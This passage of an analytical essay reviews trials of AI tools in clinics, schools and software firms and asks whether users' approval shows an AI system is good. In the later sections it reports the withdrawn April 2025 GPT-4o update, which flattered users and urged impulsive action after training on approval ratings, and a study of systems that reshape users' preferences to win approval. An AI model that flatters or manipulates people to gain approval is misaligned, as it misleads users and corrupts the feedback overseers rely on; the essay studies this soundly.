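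*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with clinicians who had the tool and visits with those who didn't, using almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The main results cover the seven weeks from 1 March.

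| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Fewer errors per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% (22% to 41%) | 88 |
| Ordering tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 36 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 55 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 72 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But the physicians saw only the records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect more complete notes rather than better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. If this disagreement was unrelated to the tool, it would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

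Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but about 60% have no recorded answer. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Treatment errors were only loosely connected to recovery, since more than half of the visits without the tool contained one but few of the patients reached in that group still felt unwell. Presumably many of them had illnesses that would have cleared up anyway.

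Patients' behaviour was an even poorer guide to the quality of their care. Of those who received inappropriate drugs, 7.9% went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up randomised trial whose main outcome was treatment failure. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves results for patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research.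 Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and 51 to use the same records system without it. Assistants who did not know the assignments phoned patients after three and fourteen days. A panel of Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or had a missed diagnosis.

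Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But once Agweyu and colleagues accounted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish an effect in either direction.

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group. The following invented figures show how this can reverse a comparison.

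| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 28 of 1,400 (2.0%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but looks worse overall because more of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. In the actual trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the statistical model pulled their estimates towards one another.

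Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, or 10 fewer per 1,000 patients. Their best estimate was five fewer, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients per group, and the trial had about 4,700. The 16,000 figure comes from the formula in the previous section, with the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician.

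The trial did find better clinical work in a review of 2,000 visits. The odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. But several specific decisions, such as whether to prescribe antibiotics for a fever or diagnose high blood pressure, did not clearly improve. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, though that figure excludes the other costs of owning such a tool.

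The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that AI Consult helped clinicians but not patients. The estimated fall in treatment failures, about a quarter, is larger in relative terms than the 13% fall in treatment errors. But failures are much rarer than errors, so a study of this size can detect 72 fewer errors per 1,000 visits far more easily than five fewer failures.

Some of the potential benefit was also lost because clinicians did not take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases.

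A clinical officer at Penda told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed a baby's heart defect without the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her account is consistent with a benefit of a few patients per thousand, since an average that small can include a few people whom the tool helped enormously, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Education: better practice, worse tests

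Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether help from AI during practice leads to learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

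One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which offered hints without directly giving away the answer. A third group practised without AI. All three groups later took a test on the same material without AI.

| | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% worse |
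| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students scored highest in practice with GPT Tutor, second highest with GPT Base and lowest unaided, so a school that judged the tools by practice scores would rank them in that order. On the test, students who had practiced unaided did as well as those who had used GPT Tutor and better than those who had used GPT Base.

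*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, attributes the result to pupils using GPT-4, the model behind both tools, as a "crutch" during practice. A pupil who copies a solution skips the work that would have taught her how to solve the next problem. Pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. Their opinion of the tool would therefore have been a poor substitute for the test.

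GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm but didn't improve test scores. Pupils who used it did much better during practice, but this advantage had disappeared by the time they worked alone. The study covered only four sessions in one subject at one school, so it doesn't show what happens when pupils use a tutor for a whole year and perhaps learn to ask it better questions.

### Software: a lot more code, a few more releases

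*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where engineers had unlimited use of two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave them a year to double their output with AI, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A *pull request* is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging adds the changes to the main program.

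He and colleagues examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Only part of this increase was due to AI. Because developers chose when to start using the tools, the researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in their output with changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining increase came as the developer used it more.

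The size of the effect is quite uncertain. He and colleagues summarised it as a single change at adoption, and their estimates ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The two methods designed for developers who adopt at different times gave 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect's growth with use is also hard to interpret, because developers who produce more code for other reasons will also use the tools more.

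Once managers set a target, staff may find ways to meet it without doing more work. He and colleagues found little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. As they acknowledge, this is evidence against gaming the target but doesn't show that the extra code was worth having.

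The company also had to check the extra code. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it responded mostly by automating the checks.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

None of this showed up in the company's measure of success. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so quality probably did not fall sharply. But that share misses defects nobody has found yet, and the study has no data on service failures, how hard the code will be to maintain, or what customers gained.

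Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work by themselves.

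| Measure | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for others to use) | 1.3 |

Developers saved 180% more sets of changes but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and prepare the release, and faster coding can only partly make up for the time this takes. Their measure of how easily one can replace the other, the *elasticity of substitution*, is 0.25, which is low. To see what this means, let $X$ be the amount of code and $H$ the human effort at the next stage, both equal to 1 before the developer adopts AI. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made only for this example, an elasticity of 0.25 gives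 an output of

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. To raise output further, the company would need more human effort at the next stage or tools that reduce the need for it.

The bottleneck explanation fits the review queues that He and colleagues found. But Demirer and colleagues calculated the elasticity from the shrinking effects, so it isn't independent evidence that people are the cause. AI tools may also produce a similar pattern by writing longer code for the same job, or by encouraging experiments that developers never intended to release.

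To find out whether anyone used the additional software, Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience. These applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

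The marketplace figures are trends without a comparison group, and they exclude software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses. The company that He and colleagues studied sells to businesses, so neither study shows whether its customers benefited.

### What does the effect depend on?

The evidence is clearest that the choice of *outcome* matters, because the same system can succeed on one measure and fail on another. The pupils with GPT Base did better during practice and worse on the test, although the pupils, the tool and the model were the same. At the software company, developers produced more pull requests, but those written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

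The design of the tool can matter too. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model, but only GPT Base lowered test scores. At Penda, clinicians had to click a button to get advice from an earlier version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic.

The way an organisation introduces a tool may be just as important. In the first month of the study by Korom and colleagues, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then started coaching clinicians and telling them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues', and in the following weeks the reduction was 13%. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, which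 may be closer to what an ordinary clinic would do.

Some users gain more than others, but findings differ on who gains most. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond that He and colleagues cite, found that less experienced workers benefit most in customer support. If so, an employer can't assume it will get the same average gain as another company. A tool that makes new staff 30% faster but doesn't help experienced staff would raise average speed by 15% at a company where half the staff are new, but by only 3% where a tenth are.

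Studies of software developers don't consistently show the same pattern. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers, although managers, who had previously written little code, had the largest increase in output. The age of the code mattered more than seniority. Output rose by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. This is broadly consistent with a trial by the research organisation METR in which AI slowed experienced developers working on mature projects.

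When studies differ in both their users and their tools, comparing them can't show which caused the different results. AI did not improve the public's medical decisions in the Oxford trial, but Penda's clinical officers wrote better treatment plans with it. The officers' medical training could explain the better result, but so could their tool, which read the patient's record and gave advice without being asked.

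There is least evidence about the *model*. None of the trials in schools or clinics compared a weaker model with a stronger one in the same tool. Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity grew with each generation of tools, but the tools' design also changed. A study by He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three model releases from the general rise in AI use. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

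### What these studies leave open

The pupils in Turkey used GPT-4 in 2023, and Penda's clinicians used GPT-4o in 2025. Developers have since released much better models. Agweyu and colleagues say that readers should treat their result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Their paper appeared nearly a year after enrolment ended, and such a delay is hard to avoid when a trial has to follow patients and have experts review their cases.

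A better model would not necessarily lead to better results. At Penda, the experts already approved of 92% of the red alerts they reviewed, so getting clinicians to act on good advice might help more than improving the advice. In the mathematics experiment, a more accurate model would have given pupils more correct solutions to copy, but it might also have explained them better, and the old results don't show which would matter more.

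The studies provide little evidence about lasting effects on skill. Korom and colleagues found that, among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over time, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. They think clinicians were learning from the tool. But the measure comes from the tool's own alerts, so clinicians may partly have learned what to write to avoid a warning. Bastani and colleagues took the pupils' tool away to see how well they worked without it, but nobody did this with the clinicians.

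All of these organisations were unusual in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement than at a typical clinic. It also had the technical staff to fix the tool quickly when clinicians complained. The software company had unlimited access to AI tools and many new projects. He and colleagues regard their estimate as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

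A handful of studies also can't show how often AI systems help in real settings, because nobody chose these clinics, schools and companies as a sample of all the places that use AI. To learn why AI helps in some settings and not others, researchers would need to vary each factor separately. A group of schools could randomly assign classes to an older or a newer model, with or without a design that withholds answers, and then test all the students without AI. Such a trial could show whether withholding answers, a safeguard that GPT-4 needed, is still necessary with a newer model.

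## Does it settle the matter if the people affected approve?

The Turkish pupils who practised with AI overestimated how much they had learned. Approval therefore raises the factual question of whether people can tell how a system affected them. It also raises the moral question of whether informed approval makes an impact good. Measurement can help answer the factual question, but it can't settle the moral one.

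### Developers who thought they were faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) compared what programmers believed about AI with how it affected their work. They recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years.

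Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

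The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. The study measured the slowdown from their own reports of how long they spent on each task. But they could not observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, so the study used random assignment to make that comparison.

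Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort with AI. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues did not establish this. A developer who prefers easier work could also reasonably approve of a tool that slows her down.

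The slowdown applies to a few experts working on large, familiar projects with early-2025 tools, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising it. METR's later work suggests the finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include a 9% slowdown, so neither result establishes a speedup.

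METR considers even these results unreliable, because developers' enthusiasm for AI interfered with the experiment. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Since the missing people and tasks were those with the highest expected gains, METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Developers in 2026 may therefore be right that AI saves them time, but the experiment can't confirm their estimates of how much.

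METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about the value of their work produced medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of eight. She is right that AI made the job eight times faster, but if the chart hardly matters to her project, she has gained very little.

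METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the error their colleagues had discovered, or their work may be different. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

An evaluator can avoid self-reports by inferring productivity from output, but this requires assumptions that may be just as doubtful. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that AI coding tools have more than doubled what a researcher there achieves, if each line is as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

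### Advice that people followed and found helpful

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether personal advice from a chatbot makes people feel better. They had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies or interests.

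Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. When asked how much the advice had made them feel better, those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. A developer with only these results might advertise the chatbot as good for well-being.

However, 59.5% of the control group, whom the chatbot had advised about their hobbies, said they had followed the advice. Those who did rated it about one point higher than those who did not. People who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation on combined questionnaires about mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and similar matters. By the follow-up, there was no clear difference between the groups.

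The participants may have been right that they felt better, but they couldn't know that a conversation about gardening would have done them about as much good. People who are ready to change something in their lives may also be more likely to follow advice and to feel better later, whatever the advice. And because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether talking to one is better than not talking to one.

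Experts' approval has a similar weakness. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts rated advice from language models above the most popular answers on the discussion site Reddit. They judged the advice without seeing what happened to anyone who took it.

Whether people approve also depends on when evaluators ask them. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that brief chatbot conversations about emotional topics made people happier at the time. A survey at the end of the conversation would pick up this effect, but Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting benefit from the conversations they studied. People's opinions of a system change as they get used to it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. How useful and competent they found it, and how close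 they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

### When a developer trains on approval

The systems in the METR and UK trials did not learn from the participants' opinions, but a system that does can become better at winning approval without becoming more useful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

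OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the problem. The new model did well on the standard tests of behaviour, but none of them specifically measured flattery. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and completed the release on 25 April. It began restoring the old version on 28 April.

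GPT-4o's users probably did like the answers they approved of, but a thumbs-up on a reply that praises a business plan doesn't show what happened to the business. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

User feedback was among the signals that OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, and it helped to expose the problem, so the episode isn't a reason for developers to ignore users. But it does show that a developer who trains a model to win approval can no longer treat approval as independent evidence that the model is good. OpenAI did not measure how many people the update harmed, so the episode can't show how far approval and benefit had diverged.

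### Which impacts people can report

People are usually the best source on their own experience. A patient knows whether the recording made her uncomfortable and whether the doctor looked at her. A nurse knows that she has begun to ignore the alarms, and a recruiter knows that he reads the chatbot's summary before the application. People can also report events reasonably well if asked soon afterwards, as the developers in METR's study did with how long each task took.

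The people affected are much less reliable when they have to judge what would have happened otherwise. They may also miss changes in their own skills, because when a tool does part of their job, they don't notice what they have lost until they have to work without it. They can't detect rare harms from their own experience either. If an assistant causes one extra treatment failure in every 200 visits, most patients will never encounter one.

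Some people can't tell how an AI system has affected them, even when the effect is serious. If a hiring tool ranks an applicant fortieth, she knows only that nobody called her. She can say whether she thinks it's fair for a machine to rank her, but she would need the operator's records to find out whether it ranked her lower because of her name.

Evaluators can therefore learn a lot from self-reports if they ask people what they experienced and use a comparison group to work out what caused it. The UK trial measured well-being entirely through self-reports, but it used a comparison group, rather than participants' own judgments, to determine whether the chatbot was responsible.

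### Why approval should count

Suppose now that everyone knows exactly what a system did. One reason to let the people affected judge it is respect for their judgement about their own lives. A patient may prefer a doctor who looks at her to a slightly more complete file, and it isn't obvious that anyone else is entitled to tell her she is wrong. Affected people also know things about their situation that experts don't, which is one reason Blili-Hamelin and colleagues gave for wider participation.

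Another reason is legitimacy, meaning what justifies some people's power over others. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) applies this idea to what philosophers call *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate. Its main example is "well-being". To say that someone is doing well is partly to report facts about her and partly to judge that they are good for her.

According to Alexandrova and Fabian, researchers who want to measure a thick concept have three options. They can treat it as a technical term and ignore the evaluation, for example by using "well-being" to mean whatever their questionnaire measures. They can make the value judgement themselves, as psychologists do when they argue that a good society is a happy one. Or they can settle the judgement through a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the research may affect. Alexandrova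 and Fabian favour the political process because governments and institutions may use the resulting measures to rearrange people's lives. To show that it is feasible, they worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to develop a definition of "thriving" together with the people concerned.

Many criteria for AI systems are thick in the same way. "Over-reliance" means relying on a system more than one should, and an "unfair" rejection is one that should not have happened. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn researchers not to present value-laden goals as purely technical. For instance, they object to OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, because people disagree about whether economic value should come first.

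These arguments support giving affected people a say in choosing the standard, which is different from making their approval the standard. Alexandrova and Fabian criticise researchers who call a life-satisfaction survey democratic on the grounds that respondents can judge their lives by whatever matters to them. Nobody asked those respondents whether life satisfaction is a fair measure of well-being. If a community helps define thriving, a later study might still find that a system its members like makes them thrive less. They would then have to reconsider either the system or the definition.

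Legitimacy is also different from goodness. A patient's consent gives a surgeon permission to operate, but it doesn't make the operation a success. In the same way, a fair vote might give the clinic the right to use its assistant even if the assistant turns out to do harm.

Philosophers disagree about whether a measure can gain legitimacy in this way. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values*, a reply to Alexandrova and Fabian, argues that matching a measure to the values of the people concerned does not make it legitimate. The paper also holds that a choice involves values only if the evidence leaves it open and it has morally significant consequences. By this test, whether AI slowed down METR's developers is not for the developers to decide. But patients have a claim to be heard on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm, because that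 judgment does depend on values.

Even people who accept the democratic argument have to make compromises. According to LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026), Alexandrova and the philosopher Alessandra Basso now argue that the demands on a measure conflict, and that researchers must resolve these conflicts case by case.

### Approval from people with few options

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form when they unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. If satisfying people's preferences is what makes an outcome good, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes. Elster thought this showed that we also need to ask how people formed their preferences.

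The economist Amartya Sen described a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). It was taken the year after the great Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. People who expect little may not report a deprivation that a doctor would see at once.

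Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less than the men earned and with no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she saw this as how things were. Nussbaum concludes that a society needs a standard of justice that does not depend on whether people are satisfied, and proposes a list of ten central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment. But someone has to write such a list, and critics have objected, as Alexandrova and Fabian note, that Nussbaum wrote hers without consulting the people it was for.

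Patients who have never had more than four minutes with a doctor may be delighted with a chatbot they can talk to for twenty. Their delight is good evidence that the chatbot is better than what they had, but it doesn't show that the service is adequate. A health authority could misuse their approval to justify not hiring more doctors.

Critics of the idea of adaptive preferences worry that it lets outsiders dismiss any opinion they dislike. Many people with serious disabilities say that their lives are good, and a researcher who attributes this to lowered expectations may simply know less about those lives than they do. Elster's account suggests a way to check whether a preference is adaptive, since an adaptive preference should change when better options become available and one based on experience should not. The clinic could let patients try both the AI assistant and a human scribe before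 asking which they prefer. It would then at least not insult patients by overruling their preference without testing it.

People can also approve of a system because they don't know about its harms, even if they haven't adapted to them. A patient who likes the assistant because the doctor now looks at her hasn't approved of errors in her file that she doesn't know about.

### Systems that change the people who judge them

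An AI system can also influence the preferences by which people judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. It represents a person's preferences at a given moment as a *reward function*, which assigns a score to each thing the system might do. In this model, the system's actions can change that function.

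In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them and would score each one at −100. But once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and would score each one at +100. Suppose the system shows him three, and that showing him nothing scores 0.

| Whose judgement counts | Scores for the three | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100, −100, −100 | −300 |
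| Bob as he is when he sees each one | −100, +100, +100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100, +100, +100 | +300 |

The system produced Bob's approval at the end, so that approval can't justify what the system did to get it, even though the approval is sincere and Bob may know exactly what the system did. A developer who trained the system to maximise Bob's satisfaction over time would be rewarding it for converting him.

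Going by Bob's original preferences can also go wrong, though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot always served the preferences he started with, it would reinforce those patterns even after he might have outgrown them. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so a system that served his original ambition would make him miserable.

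An evaluator could instead use the preferences people would have had without the system. Bob's conversion would then not count as a justification. But this would also give a good teacher or therapist no credit for improving what people want, and helping people change is sometimes the system's purpose.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. Each one either allows influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule permits an action only if the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences he might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. The researchers also point out that one can't distinguish manipulation from education from the mathematics. If we replace the conspiracy theories with an unfamiliar kind of music that Bob learns to love, the scores could be the same, but few people would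 object.

These examples are invented, and the paper doesn't measure how often real systems change people's preferences. The GPT-4o episode is related but different, because the model learned to satisfy a taste for agreement that users already had. The study by Akbulut and colleagues comes closer. It found that seeking advice from AI can influence people's stated willingness to seek advice from other people. Someone who has stopped consulting her friends may rate a chatbot more highly partly because she no longer has anything to compare it with.

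### Can better approval solve the problem?

Defenders of approval can answer that only *informed* approval should count. The clinic would tell patients the error rate before asking them, and METR would show developers their own times. This corrects ignorance and lets people explain why they still approve. A developer who learns that AI makes her 19% slower may still want it because the work is less tiring. But someone has to measure the impact before anyone can be informed about it, so informed approval can't replace the trial. Information also doesn't help Bob, who may know all the facts and still be a conspiracy theorist.

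Another answer is to rely on *retrospective* judgement, because people often understand an experience better once it is over. This would have helped the pupils in Turkey, who could have reconsidered the tool after seeing their test results. But Bob's case shows that the longer a system has to influence someone, the less independent that person's final opinion becomes. Carroll and colleagues think a standard method of training language models has this weakness. People compare finished answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose, so it may learn to win them over by flattery or by hiding information. Asking people for their views before, during and after they use a system would at least reveal a change of mind, which evaluators could then investigate.

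*Deliberation* requires more of people. In *The thick and thin of public involvement*, Tennison (2025) distinguishes "thin" involvement, which collects people's immediate reactions, from "thick" involvement, which requires them to think hard about a complex question. A panel of patients who hear the evidence, question the vendor and listen to one another is much thicker than a thumbs-up, which is about as thin as involvement can be. A panel may also weaken adaptive preferences, because a person who thought poor treatment was normal may learn that others are treated better. However, panels are small and time-consuming, so the people a system harms most may not be on them. Participants may also defer to whoever speaks most confidently.

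A more modest position is that approval is necessary but not sufficient, so an impact counts as good only if the people affected approve and independent measures also show a benefit. This prevents a developer from using adapted, uninformed or manufactured approval as proof of success. But it also lets disapproval alone rule out an impact, and disapproval can be just as mistaken. Penda's patients, for example, seemed to respond to whether they got the medicine they wanted rather than whether it was appropriate. If their approval were necessary, a tool that correctly reduced inappropriate prescribing could be rejected because patients didn't get the medicine they wanted.

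It makes more sense to weigh disapproval according to what people are objecting to. When patients object to being recorded, their objection is itself a large part of the harm, and the clinic should normally accept it. When they object to getting fewer antibiotics, the clinic should find out why and explain its reasons, but it doesn't have to give in.

### Ninety in favour and ten against

So far, the affected people could have been a single person. When they disagree, someone has to combine their judgements. Imagine that the clinic's assistant affects 100 patients. Ninety benefit slightly because the doctor pays them more attention, and each gains 1 unit of well-being. The other ten have an accent that the system transcribes badly. Errors get into their files, and each loses 15 units. If everyone knows this and votes in their own interest, 90% will approve, but the total effect is

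$$90 \times 1 + 10 \times (-15) = -60.$$

A vote measures how many people gain but not how much, so it can also reject a system whose total effect is positive. If 90 people each lost 1 unit and 10 each gained 15, only 10% would approve of the system, even though its total effect would be +60.

Asking people how strongly they feel may not solve the problem. Suppose the clinic uses a five-point scale from −2 ("very bad") to +2 ("very good"). The ninety answer +1 and the ten answer −2. The average is +0.7, which looks like a clear success because the scale cannot show that the loss is fifteen times as large as the gain.

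Relying on the total also has problems, because it means assuming that a unit means the same for every patient and that a small gain for many people can make up for a large loss to a few. If the ten lost only 8 units each, the total would be +10, but they would have just as much reason to complain about the errors in their files. Economists sometimes defend such a result by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers. Here the ninety could hand over 80 of their 90 units and still be slightly better off. But unless someone arranges the compensation, the ten patients are still worse off. If they lost 15 units each, the winners' gains wouldn't cover the losses.

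The result also depends on who counts as affected. If the version with losses of 8 units also includes 20 specialists who rely on the notes and lose 1 unit each checking them, the total falls from +10 to −10, although 75% of the 120 people still approve. Relationship advice raises the same difficulty, because it can affect the user's partner, who never talks to the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which flattering AI advice made people less inclined to be considerate in conflicts with others.

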